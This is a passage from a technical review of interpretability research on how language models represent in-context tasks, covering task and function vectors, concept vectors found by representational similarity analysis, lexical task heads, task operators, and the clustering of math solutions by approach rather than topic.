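Both methods take activations from the last token before an answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined other points in the prompt. They used three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. These format tokens were identical in all tasks, so the researchers could compare activations at the same token across tasks.

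At each format token, the researchers tested whether a linear classifier could identify which of 14 simple tasks the prompt demonstrated. They also inserted the token's activation at the same place in a prompt without demonstrations to see whether the model would then perform the task.

After one complete example, the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at every format token. They also did well on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, so the words in the examples can't explain the result. But with few exceptions, inserting the activations made the model perform the task only when they came from the colon right before the answer. This pattern is called "just-in-time" because the task is readable throughout the prompt, but a form of it that can make the model perform the task appears when it is needed and is gone at the next token.

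The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Li and colleagues partly restored the task by moving activations to the final colon from the colon after Q, which the model processes before it sees the query. So some usable information is already present at that point, and part of the failure comes from where the researchers inserted it. Classifiers trained only on the other format tokens also recognized tasks from the final colon. They were always right for tasks that don't involve selecting or rearranging list items, and right about 75% to 80% of the time for those that do. The form of the task that classifiers can read and the form that the model uses seem to occupy overlapping parts of the activation space.

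The vectors at the final colon improve as the model is given more demonstrations. Li and colleagues extracted them after up to 32 examples, and for 12 of the 14 tasks the vectors' accuracy rose along with the model's own. The exceptions in Gemma 3 were counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list of three words. All three models got better at counting with more examples, but their task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) considers a task vector to have formed only if it does nearly as well as the demonstrations and better than the query alone. By that criterion, no task vector formed for counting. The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that a single activation may not be able to start.

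### How much of a task one vector covers

Li and colleagues also gave the models tasks with several answers. In one, the model must translate the first item, name the manufacturer of the second and give the antonym of the third, so the input "system, Lancia Flavia, unlucky" requires the output "système, Fiat, lucky". A vector taken from the final colon made the models produce the first answer but not the others. In some tasks that apply one operation throughout, such as reversing a list, a single vector worked for the whole output. How much of the output a vector covers seems to depend on whether the task splits into unrelated parts.

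The missing parts were found later in the text, at the commas between the answers. When the researchers inserted activations from these commas at the matching commas in a prompt without demonstrations, the next answer was correct in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. Activations from the colon, inserted at the same commas, produced a correct answer less than 0.5% of the time. Each comma's activation helped only with the answer right after it, and accuracy on any remaining answers was below 2%. Accuracy with the comma activations was also lower than for the same tasks on their own, so Li and colleagues think the full representation of each part is spread over the colon and the commas.

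They also found that the vector for antonyms differs slightly depending on whether antonyms are the whole task or the first step of a longer one, even though the model's first answer is the same in both cases. So the model doesn't reuse one fixed vector for the antonym rule. The difference may partly reflect the other words in the longer prompts. It may also be information about later steps, which the model can't act on yet.

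The researchers acknowledge that these results depend on inserting one activation at one layer. A task that fails to transfer may still have a compact representation spread over several layers. The choice of method also matters. Function vectors showed the same pattern as task vectors in Qwen3, but the researchers could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3. They suspect the vectors were too small relative to Gemma's activations.

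### Rules that depend on the details of the input

The tasks studied in 2023 mostly map one word to another, and Hendel and colleagues warned that harder tasks might need more than a single vector. Later work has largely supported this. Yanaka and Yamamoto compared two tasks on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Vectors for finding the negating word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the words that the negation applies to reached between 0% and 50%, even though the researchers used only sentences that the models had handled correctly when given demonstrations.

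Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, offer an explanation. For any attention head, let *u* be its output when the prompt contains demonstrations and *u′* what the output would be if the head ignored them. Then

$$u=w\,u'+b$$

where *b* is the head's contribution from the demonstrations and *w* is the share of its attention that remains on other tokens. This holds exactly for every input. Demonstrations therefore have two effects: they add something, and they turn down what the head takes from the rest of the prompt. A function vector reproduces only an addition, and the same one for every input. Xiong and colleagues averaged *w* and *b* over prompts for every head and for many positions, and applied them to prompts without demonstrations. They call the result a *task operator*. Because *w* multiplies the head's current output,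 its effect varies with the input. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | No demonstrations | Function vector | Task vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2% | 64% | 53% | 72% | 71% |
| Uppercase | 0% | 51% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 6% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 2% | 2% | 28% | 38% |
| School maths problems | 38% | 42% | 41% | 76% | 80% |

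The older methods recover much of the benefit of demonstrations on word-level tasks and very little on the others. They may do somewhat better under other conditions, since the researchers gave every method the same eight demonstrations, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts with ten each. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, function vectors reached 57% on removing duplicates, against 77% with demonstrations. On maths, the demonstrations may help by showing how to lay out the working and the answer rather than by identifying the task, since a model can recognise a maths problem without any examples.

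Xiong and colleagues also tested where the information sits. In Qwen3-4B, applying the operator only at the fixed tokens of the prompt's template was enough for translation (67% accuracy) but not for reversing a sequence (8%). Accuracy on reversal rose to 39% when they also included the positions of the input words and the output. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a related limit from theory. It conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. According to Xiong and colleagues' summary of its proof, adding such a vector can produce only "rank-one" predictors. These are roughly maps whose outputs all lie along one direction, so they can't reverse a list.

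### A rule is narrower than a task type

For word-level tasks, these interventions show that models use a compact code for an input–output rule. This is better causal evidence than most probing studies offer for any task property. But "give the capital of this country" is a much narrower task than "recall a fact". A vector for capitals combines the operation (recalling a fact) with its domain (capitals), and none of these experiments separates the two.

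Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors lie closer together when the tasks belong to the same category, such as translation or factual knowledge. But tasks in the same category also share answer words. Translating from French and translating from Spanish both produce English, which could be enough to bring their vectors together. The composition experiments come closer to showing a reusable part of a task, since "use the last item" worked with several operations, but choosing a position in a list is still a very specific instruction.

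The function-vector procedure would also tend to miss a representation of a broad task type. A head that encoded only that the task is to recall a fact wouldn't specify whether to follow "Peru" with its capital, its currency or its main language. It would barely raise the probability of "Lima", so it would rank low in step 4, even if the model relied on it.

A better test would be to look for what several rules of one type have in common. For translation, researchers could subtract the vector for forming French plurals from the vector for translating English into French. Both tasks produce French words, so the difference shouldn't just reflect the output language. They could do the same for German and average the two differences. If adding this average to a vector for forming Spanish plurals made the model translate into Spanish instead, that would be evidence that the model represents translation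 itself.

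## Does the representation of a task survive a change of format, language or prompt?

The function vectors described above came from prompts with one layout, in which an answer follows each input word. A model might represent "opposite of" differently when a user asks for opposites in French or offers four options to choose from. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this by posing the same relation in three formats:

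| Format | Example of a demonstration | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Open question in English | resistant → susceptible | An English word |
| Open question in French | chaud → froid | A French word |
| Multiple choice in English | unveil → ? (a) optional (b) mild (c) con (d) conceal → (d) | A letter |

If a model has an abstract representation of the relation, that representation should be the same in all three formats. The researchers tested seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each format, 1,050 in all, and ran them on two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

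### Function vectors change with the format

Opiełka and colleagues ranked attention heads with the same kind of causal test as Todd and colleagues, but averaged the results over all three formats so that a head useful in only one would rank lower. They then summed the outputs of the top heads for each prompt. In the larger Llama model, the resulting vectors for open and multiple-choice versions of the same relation were nearly perpendicular. Vectors for different relations with the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

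Changing the language matters less than changing the format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the two Llama models, found that function vectors for English and French antonyms clustered together when the questions were open-ended. The vectors for multiple-choice antonym questions formed a separate cluster with those for multiple-choice questions about categories.

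When the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to write out the chosen word instead of a letter, the function vectors still clustered by format, so the kind of answer doesn't explain the clustering. Three heads in the larger Llama model ranked in the top ten for every format, and their outputs for the same relation were also nearly perpendicular between open and multiple-choice prompts. The formats therefore differ in more than which heads they use.

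### How to find a concept vector

The causal test selects heads by their effect on the answer. To look for an abstract code, Opiełka and colleagues instead selected heads by how their outputs group the prompts. They used *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience:

1. Record a head's output at the final token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
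3. Write down the pattern expected if only the relation mattered: 1 for two prompts with the same relation, whatever their format, and 0 for any other pair.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists. This is the head's score.
5. Repeat for every head, keep the few with the highest scores, and add up their outputs. The sum is the *concept vector*.

For head *j* in layer ℓ, with $r_i$ as the relation in prompt $p_i$, the score is

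$$s_{\ell j}=\rho\Big(\cos\big(a_{\ell j}(p_i),a_{\ell j}(p_k)\big),\ \mathbb{1}[r_i=r_k]\Big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i>k$$

For a small example, take four prompts: antonyms and plurals, each as an open question and as multiple choice. They make six pairs.

| Pairs of prompts | Expected | Cosines, head A | Cosines, head B | Cosines, head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, different format (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
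| Same format, different relation (2 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both different (2 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

Head A encodes only the relation, head B only the format, and head C both equally. The method would choose head A.

The best head in the 2025 study, which covered antonyms, categories and translation, scored 0.75. The concept vectors, built from the top three heads, had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice versions of the same relation. They also grouped by the correct relation when the model answered incorrectly, which suggests that recognizing a relation and producing the answer are partly separate. The 2026 vectors still carry some information about format. In the larger Llama model, vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

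The two kinds of vector are made up of mostly different heads, though these lie at similar depths. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads for one kind included between zero and four of the top 20 for the other. The separation is less clear further down the rankings. In the smaller Qwen model, the two top-100 lists shared 39 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance.

### The more abstract vector has less effect

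Opiełka and colleagues selected the concept heads because these heads group prompts by relation, so that grouping alone is weak evidence that the model has an abstract code. Steering is a more independent check. The researchers wrote ambiguous prompts containing three examples of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, and then a query, which the models tend to translate. They added a vector for the first relation and measured how the next-token probabilities changed.

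With the query "salty", the larger Llama model gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The antonym vectors changed this as follows:

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open, French | Start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
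| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector thus carries over its original format. In general, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched, but the effects of concept vectors varied less with the format they came from.

Concept vectors for antonyms taken from English prompts also work in Spanish. In a further test, the ambiguous prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. The vectors made the model more likely to answer "vivo" (alive) with "muerto" (dead) rather than with an English word. So the vector seems to supply the antonym relation, while the prompt determines the language.

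The evidence that concept vectors carry over from multiple choice is less consistent. In the 2025 study, the function vectors and concept vectors for antonyms that came from multiple-choice prompts both had almost no effect on ambiguous prompts.

Concept vectors also do badly when the prompt contains no examples. In a 2025 study, function vectors produced the right answer about 50% of the time in the smaller Llama model, compared with 14% for concept vectors. In the larger model, the figures were 58% and 2%. A concept vector can strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates, but it can rarely make the model perform the task without examples.

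Opiełka and colleagues checked whether the causal test had missed the concept heads because it moved head outputs only between prompts of the same format. In the larger Llama model, they inserted outputs from intact prompts in one format into disrupted prompts in another, for all six combinations of formats. For each combination, the five heads with the largest effects included at least one of the top function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads.

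The most abstract code found in the study is therefore not the one that contributes most to the answer. The paper offers two explanations. The concept heads may detect the relation and pass it on to the function-vector heads, which carry it out. Or they may belong to a backup route that the model doesn't normally need. Deleting the concept heads could help decide between these explanations. If the concept heads supply the function-vector heads, deleting them should change the function-vector heads' outputs. If they are a backup, deleting them should affect the model's answers mainly when the function-vector heads are missing too.

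### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next", with a different result. It tested each relation in three formats. In the first, the model had to continue a familiar list, such as "Monday → Tuesday" or "seven → eight". In the second, it saw a string such as ". a c . * b . d" and had to give the nearest letter before or after the star. The third was the same as the second, but with words instead of letters.

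No head in the Llama models scored above 0.16 for these relations. The vectors grouped by the kind of list or by whether the prompt contained words or letters. But the larger model got 98% of the familiar lists and 62% of the star problems right, so it could often find what came next without a shared linear code for "next".

The researchers argue that the lack of such a code limits how well the model generalizes. They gave the larger model letter puzzles such as "If 'abc' becomes 'abd', what does 'ghi' become?" The prompt included the alphabet to use, which was sometimes shuffled. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and fell to zero as more letters moved out of place. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the missing code caused the failures. The model might also have failed because the alphabetical order it had memorized interfered with the new one.

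The comparison between lists and stars is also harder than the one between open and multiple-choice antonyms. Continuing the days of the week requires recall, while finding the letter after a star requires reading positions in the prompt. People use "next" for both, but a model could reasonably compute them in different ways. The researchers also acknowledge that a method based on linear similarity would miss a nonlinear representation.

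### Instructions and demonstrations

People usually give a chat model instructions rather than examples. The instruction "Give the capital of Egypt" and the example-based prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, Egypt →" have the same correct answer. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the function vectors that the two kinds of prompt produce.

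They used 50 simple datasets and had a large Llama model write many instructions for each task. For each smaller model they studied, they kept the five instructions that worked best. To measure each attention head's effect, they also needed prompts without the task information. Shuffling the answers removes that information only when the prompt uses demonstrations, so they replaced the instructions with text of similar length and probability: random tokens, Wikipedia extracts or instructions for other tasks.

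In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%. But the most effective heads for instructions were mostly different from those for demonstrations. Of the top 20 for each, seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would have fewer than one in common on average.

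Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from the heads chosen for one kind of prompt while the model processed the other kind. Heads chosen for instructions were more useful with demonstrations than heads chosen for demonstrations were with instructions. This asymmetry suggests that the model handles the two kinds of prompt with partly overlapping mechanisms.

Adding both vectors to a model usually raised accuracy more than adding either one. For some models and tests, however, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the model's activations. The higher accuracy is therefore not by itself clear evidence that the two vectors contain different information.

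Training after pretraining matters more for instruction vectors than for demonstration vectors. In the OLMo 2 family, which has a public version from each training stage, demonstration vectors worked even in the base model. Instruction vectors improved after instruction tuning and again after preference training, but hardly changed after the final reinforcement-learning stage. Instruction vectors taken from fully trained models also worked in three of the corresponding base models, almost as well as in the fully trained models themselves.

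Davidson and colleagues conclude that different prompts do not produce a common task representation through function vectors, but they say they can't rule out a common representation of another kind.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a representation that instructions and demonstrations share, in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted each attention head's output directly into word predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head in layer 16 gave "cities" and "towns" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and a list of countries with their capitals. The list doesn't contain the word "city", so the head can't just be copying it. For a question about which firm makes a car, the same head gave "companies".

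Yang and colleagues call these *lexical task heads*. A head counts as one if, for at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, its ten most likely words include a word from a preset list describing the task. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads appeared with both instructions and demonstrations. The lexical heads were mostly different from the function-vector heads.

The researchers then took the heads' average outputs from either kind of prompt, scaled them up and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Both sources had similar effects, recovering 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task. The outputs are specific to the task, since those from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some heads. Base models also had lexical task heads, usually fewer but with comparable effects.

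These heads may often encode the kind of answer required instead of the relation. "Cities" doesn't distinguish a country's capital from its largest city, and the words for the translation tasks name only the target language. "Opposite", which appears for antonyms, describes a relation better, as do "next" and "previous", which appear for the corresponding tasks. The appearance of "next" and "previous" doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because Yang and colleagues tested familiar sequences, not the star problems.

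### When two tasks compete

A model's accuracy on a task can depend on how the prompt is worded, and Yang and colleagues found that lexical heads explain some of this variation. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of a task's lexical heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the heads' activity rose with accuracy as examples were added to the prompt. The relationship is partly causal, because replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones corrected some of the answers.

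Other failures involve a competing task. One prompt paired "Siri" with "Apple" and the missile "Hwasong-6" with "North Korea", then asked about the "Bluesmobile", a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was the manufacturer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The second example fits two tasks because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. Compared with prompts with clear examples, prompts containing it activated fewer of the heads for companies and activated the heads for countries more strongly.

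A task with number lists showed the same effect. After the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model picked the even number from a new pair 94% of the time. When the second example was [4, 3] → 4, accuracy fell to 0%. But both examples then also fit the rule "pick the first number", so the prompt didn't establish which rule the researchers meant. The result shows that ambiguity changes which task the model performs. It shows less about why the model fails at a task that the prompt specifies clearly.

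### Why some studies find a shared code and others don't

These results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies selected different heads and changed different things.

Davidson and colleagues selected heads by comparing informative prompts with uninformative ones, but they used different kinds of uninformative prompts for demonstrations and instructions. Shuffled demonstrations still show the kind of answer wanted, while irrelevant instructions usually don't. A head that supplies only this information would therefore rank higher for instructions, even if it did the same thing in both cases. This may explain some of the difference between their two sets of heads.

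They also averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept only the top 20, so a head that matters for one task under both styles could be missing from both lists. Yang and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, with a lenient threshold, and looked for the same words under both styles, which makes shared heads easier to find. The 73% figure and the four heads out of 20 therefore measure different things.

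Changes to the prompt also differ in size. Replacing an instruction with examples does not change the answer to an open question. Switching to multiple choice adds an operation, because the model has to compare the options and select one. A representation could therefore survive the first change but not the second.

Finally, a low cosine between two whole vectors doesn't show that they have no code in common. Suppose the first two coordinates encode the format and the last two the relation:

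| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 1, 0) |
| Plural | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 3, 0, 1) |

Two vectors in the same format have a cosine of 0.9, like the average that Opiełka and colleagues reported for function vectors. The two antonym vectors encode the relation identically but have a cosine of only 0.1, because the format is the larger part of each vector. Subtracting the plural vector from the antonym vector gives (0, 0, 1, −1) in both formats, so the cosine between these differences is 1.

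Something similar may be true of real function vectors. When Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into disrupted open-ended English prompts, the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 23 percentage points, so the outputs contained something useful in both formats. The parallelism score, which compares differences between vectors instead of whole vectors, could show whether that shared part encodes the relation.

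## Do models group problems by method or by subject?

Counting the whole numbers below 50 that have exactly three divisors is a number theory problem, and counting the triangles with whole-number sides and a perimeter of 12 is a geometry problem. A student can solve both by listing the possibilities and checking each one. Finding the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰ is also a number theory problem, but the usual method is to look for a repeating pattern in the last digits of 7, 49, 343 and so on. A model that groups problems by subject should process the two number theory problems alike, whereas a model that groups them by method should process the two listing problems alike.

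*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters group problems by method or by subject. "Approach" here means the solution pattern that a model carries out. The experiments show that the models' activations form groups that cut across topics, but it's less clear that these are groups of methods, because solutions that use the same method also tend to have similar text.

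### From a written solution to a cluster

The researchers used 3,800 problems from five sources. GSM8K and MathQA contain word problems, DeepMind Mathematics contains computer-generated exercises, and MATH and NuminaMath contain contest problems. The sources divide their problems into 19 topics in all, and the researchers took 200 problems from each. For each model, they then did the following:

1. Have the model write a solution, choosing the most likely token at every step.
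2. Run the problem and the solution through the model again in a single pass. This *replay* makes it possible to measure activations and gradients on exactly the text that the model wrote. Ignore the problem statement and anything after the final answer.
3. For every module of the network, compute three numbers that summarize the whole solution.
4. Join these numbers into one long vector, the solution's *signature*. Scale it to length one, compress it to 20 coordinates and scale it again.
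5. Apply k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into groups so that each point lies close to its group's average. Let it choose between 5 and 12 groups, without seeing the topic labels.

Let *R* be the set of reasoning tokens, $h_{m,t}$ the output of module *m* at token *t*, $d_m$ the number of coordinates in that output, and $\theta_m$ the module's weights. The loss $\mathcal L$ is the average of −log *p* over the reasoning tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token it wrote. The three numbers are

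$$a_m=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\frac{\lVert h_{m,t}\rVert_1}{d_m},\qquad r_m=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\frac{\lVert h_{m,t}\rVert_2^2}{d_m}},\qquad \iota_m=a_m\cdot\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_m}\mathcal L\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta_m\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first two measure how large the module's outputs are, and $r_m$ gives more weight to extreme values. The third is large if the module is active and small changes to its weights would make the solution noticeably more or less likely.

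Goudarzi and colleagues clustered each source separately for each model. This gave 40 sets of clusters, with 225 clusters in total.

### Testing the clusters

They scored each set by its *silhouette*. For a single solution, let *a* be the average distance to the other solutions in its cluster and *b* the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The solution's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so it is close to 1 if the clusters are tight and far apart and close to 0 if they overlap. In all 40 sets, the clusters had a higher silhouette than any of 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes.

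This test is easy to pass because k-means forms compact groups, so it would beat random labels even on points spread evenly over a square. The average silhouette was only 0.20, and for MATH the algorithm selected five clusters in every model, the fewest allowed. The solutions may vary gradually rather than fall into separate types.

The researchers asked two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to judge what the members of each cluster have in common. Each judge read the five solutions nearest the cluster's center and passed the cluster if it could name a specific approach that at least four of the five followed. Labels such as "algebraic manipulation" were too generic to count. The judges passed 82% and 77% of the clusters, but only 6% and 11% of the controls, which were sets of five solutions picked at random from other clusters for the same model and source.

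One cluster of GSM8K solutions includes answers to problems about how many pictures three children drew, how long stained clothes need to soak and the profit on a cow. In each solution, the model works out several named quantities and then combines them.

In a further experiment, the researchers wrote two paraphrases of each of 50 problems, plus an average of 2.6 versions per problem that asked for different methods, and clustered the new solutions. They counted a change of method as effective if a problem's versions fell into at least two clusters, but scored each paraphrase individually, so the two published rates aren't directly comparable. The last column of the table allows a fairer comparison. For example, if 28% of paraphrases left the original problem's cluster, at most 56% of problems had a paraphrase that did, because each problem had two.

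| Model | Problems that changed cluster with the method | Paraphrases that stayed in the original cluster | Most problems that paraphrasing could have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 72% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 84% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 78% | 44% |
| Ministral-8B | 94% | 82% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 48% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 68% | 76% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 70% | 60% |
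| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 78% | 72% | 56% |

In seven of the eight models, changing the method moved more problems to a different cluster than paraphrasing could have. The same seven met the criteria that Goudarzi and colleagues had set in advance. Mistral-7B did not meet them because about half of the paraphrased problems changed cluster.

### Agreement with topic labels

The *Rand index* measures how far two groupings agree. It is the share of pairs of problems that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Unrelated groupings can agree on many pairs by chance. Suppose there are 200 problems, 50 for each combination of two topics and two methods. Grouping by topic and grouping by method then agree on 9,900 of the 19,900 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.50, although topic and method are unrelated. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects for this:

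$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{n_{12}-E}{\tfrac12(n_1+n_2)-E},\qquad E=\frac{n_1n_2}{N}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second groupings put together, $n_{12}$ is the number that both put together, *N* is the total number of pairs, and *E* is the value of $n_{12}$ expected by chance. The index is 1 when the groupings are identical. In the example, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both 9,900, $n_{12}$ is 4,900 and *E* is about 4,925, so the index is very close to 0.

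Goudarzi and colleagues clustered the same written solutions by activations and by TF-IDF word weights. The index of agreement with the topic labels was 0.10 for the activation clusters and 0.38 for the TF-IDF clusters. The difference is largest where one topic allows many methods. In MATH and NuminaMath, only one of the 86 activation clusters drew more than 70% of its problems from a single topic.

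The clusters therefore don't simply reproduce the topics. But their low index with topics isn't evidence that they match methods, since a random grouping would also score about 0. Researchers could test this directly with MathQA, which lists the operations that solve each problem, by calculating the index between the clusters and those lists.

### Method, or manner of writing?

The text comparison makes it unlikely that the activation clusters merely reflect vocabulary. However, TF-IDF weights capture little of a solution's length, layout or proportion of equations, and Goudarzi and colleagues had no baseline for these features. Length could affect the signature because different tokens' contributions to the gradient are more likely to cancel out in a longer solution, which makes the gradient of the average loss smaller. Scaling the signature to unit norm doesn't remove this effect, because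 $\iota_m$ still shrinks relative to $a_m$ and $r_m$.

The experiment with different methods has the same weakness. Asking a model to list cases instead of setting up an equation changes the length and layout of its solution, while rewording the problem usually doesn't. The experiment still shows that the clusters depend more on the solution than on the wording of the problem. To separate the method from the writing, researchers could ask for the same method in a much terser style and check whether the cluster changes.

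The signature also discards the direction of the activations. Suppose a module has two coordinates and its output is (3, 0) for algebra and (0, 3) for geometry. In both cases $a_m$ is 1.5 and $r_m$ is about 2.1, so neither number distinguishes the subjects, although a linear probe could separate them perfectly. But if one method produced outputs twice as large as another, both numbers would be twice as large too. The low agreement with topics may therefore come partly from the choice of features, and the model could still represent topics clearly.

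A cluster did not count as a success if its label only restated its main topic, so plain topic clusters can't have inflated the 77% and 82%. But a label narrower than the topic did count, and a narrow topic can be hard to distinguish from a method. DeepMind Mathematics generates its exercises from templates, and a cluster might consist mostly of exercises from one template. GSM8K has a single topic label, so almost any specific description is narrower. The contest problems are better evidence of grouping by method, because their clusters mix topics and the judges still found a shared approach in 70% to 78% of the clusters.

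Even there, some labels are broad. One cluster, labeled as turning constraints into equations and eliminating variables, contains problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. That label describes much of contest mathematics. It also poorly fits one of the five solutions, which counts how often each digit occurs in a range of numbers and then works out when a fraction becomes a whole number.

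The controls were also easy to tell apart from real clusters, because the real sets came from a cluster's center, where solutions are most alike. The judges did not assess the text clusters, whose central solutions might often share an approach too. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that human checks would strengthen the interpretation. They describe the clusters as signatures of recurring behavior, not a complete account of the mechanism.

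Clustering each source separately prevents clusters from merely reflecting differences in style between sources. But it can't show whether listing cases in a school problem resembles listing cases in a contest problem. The experiment with different methods mixed the sources, but it measured whether problems changed cluster, not whether problems from different sources shared one.

### Groups of tasks across nine models

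Studies that compare more varied tasks find broader groups. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, examined how accuracy suffers when engineers store a model's weights in fewer bits. As part of this work, they measured the activation of every attention head on 22 benchmark tasks and subtracted the head's average over all tasks. They then grouped the tasks by the cosine between these profiles. Five groups recurred across nine models from four families:

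| Group | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Formal or structured | Matching brackets, logic puzzles, tracing algorithms |
| Short completion | Resolving a pronoun, supplying the last word of a passage |
| Reading comprehension | Answering questions about a given text |
| Factual recall | Quiz questions, facts from Wikidata |
| Multiple-choice selection | School science questions, choosing a plausible continuation |

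Every model separated the formal tasks from all the others, and this was the clearest division. The grouping of a few tasks varied between models. Language identification fell in the formal group in seven models, while one commonsense benchmark had seven different sets of neighbors.

These groups fit Hu and Ramachandran's interpretation that tasks cluster by what they demand of the model, but prompt layout could also explain them, because each task is a single benchmark with its own style of prompt. The easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions, were grouped together in all nine models. The halves share a format and a subject, so it isn't surprising that the difference in difficulty was too small to separate them.

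The study also contains some evidence on whether accuracy depends on the profiles. Storing the weights in 4 bits changed the profiles, and tasks whose profiles changed direction more lost more accuracy (a correlation of 0.38), but the correlation fell to 0.05 after the researchers controlled for the model and the category of task. The direction of a task's profile therefore carries some information about the kind of task, but shifts in that direction do not explain the loss of accuracy.

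### When a change of subject changes the circuit

A *circuit* is a set of connections between a model's components that can reproduce the model's behavior on a task when researchers disable the rest. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) estimated how much each connection contributed to the answer on each prompt. They clustered the prompts by their most important connections and then looked for a circuit for each cluster.

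The prompts came from four tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence, finding which object is in a given box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. Each of the three models was tested only on the tasks it could do. The prompts formed seven clusters in GPT-2, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in Llama-3.1-8B, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, which was tested on two tasks, circuits from random groups of prompts worked about equally well on both. However, each task has its own sentence templates, so clustering the prompts by their words might also have separated the tasks.

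Comparing prompts within a single task separates method from subject more directly. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should be completed with "Mary". Rai and colleagues replaced the names with single letters, which changes the vocabulary but not the rule. When they sorted the prompts into two clusters, the name prompts and letter prompts separated perfectly in all three models. The circuits also differed. On letter prompts, the letter circuit retained 83% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer, and the name circuit retained 56%. On name prompts, the letter circuit retained 60% and the name circuit 73%. The model therefore seems to use partly different components to apply the same rule when the vocabulary changes.

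But problems in different clusters don't always use different mechanisms. In Llama, addition problems that began "how much is" formed their own cluster, apart from two other phrasings. Yet the circuit for each phrasing retained at least 96% of the model's preference on prompts with the other two phrasings.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants in this way. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. The clusters separated the variants well in those seven pairs. In the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

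### Task types in the model's uncertainty

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, used a much simpler measurement. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token, but researchers can apply the same conversion at any layer. Ali and colleagues did this and calculated the entropy at each layer:

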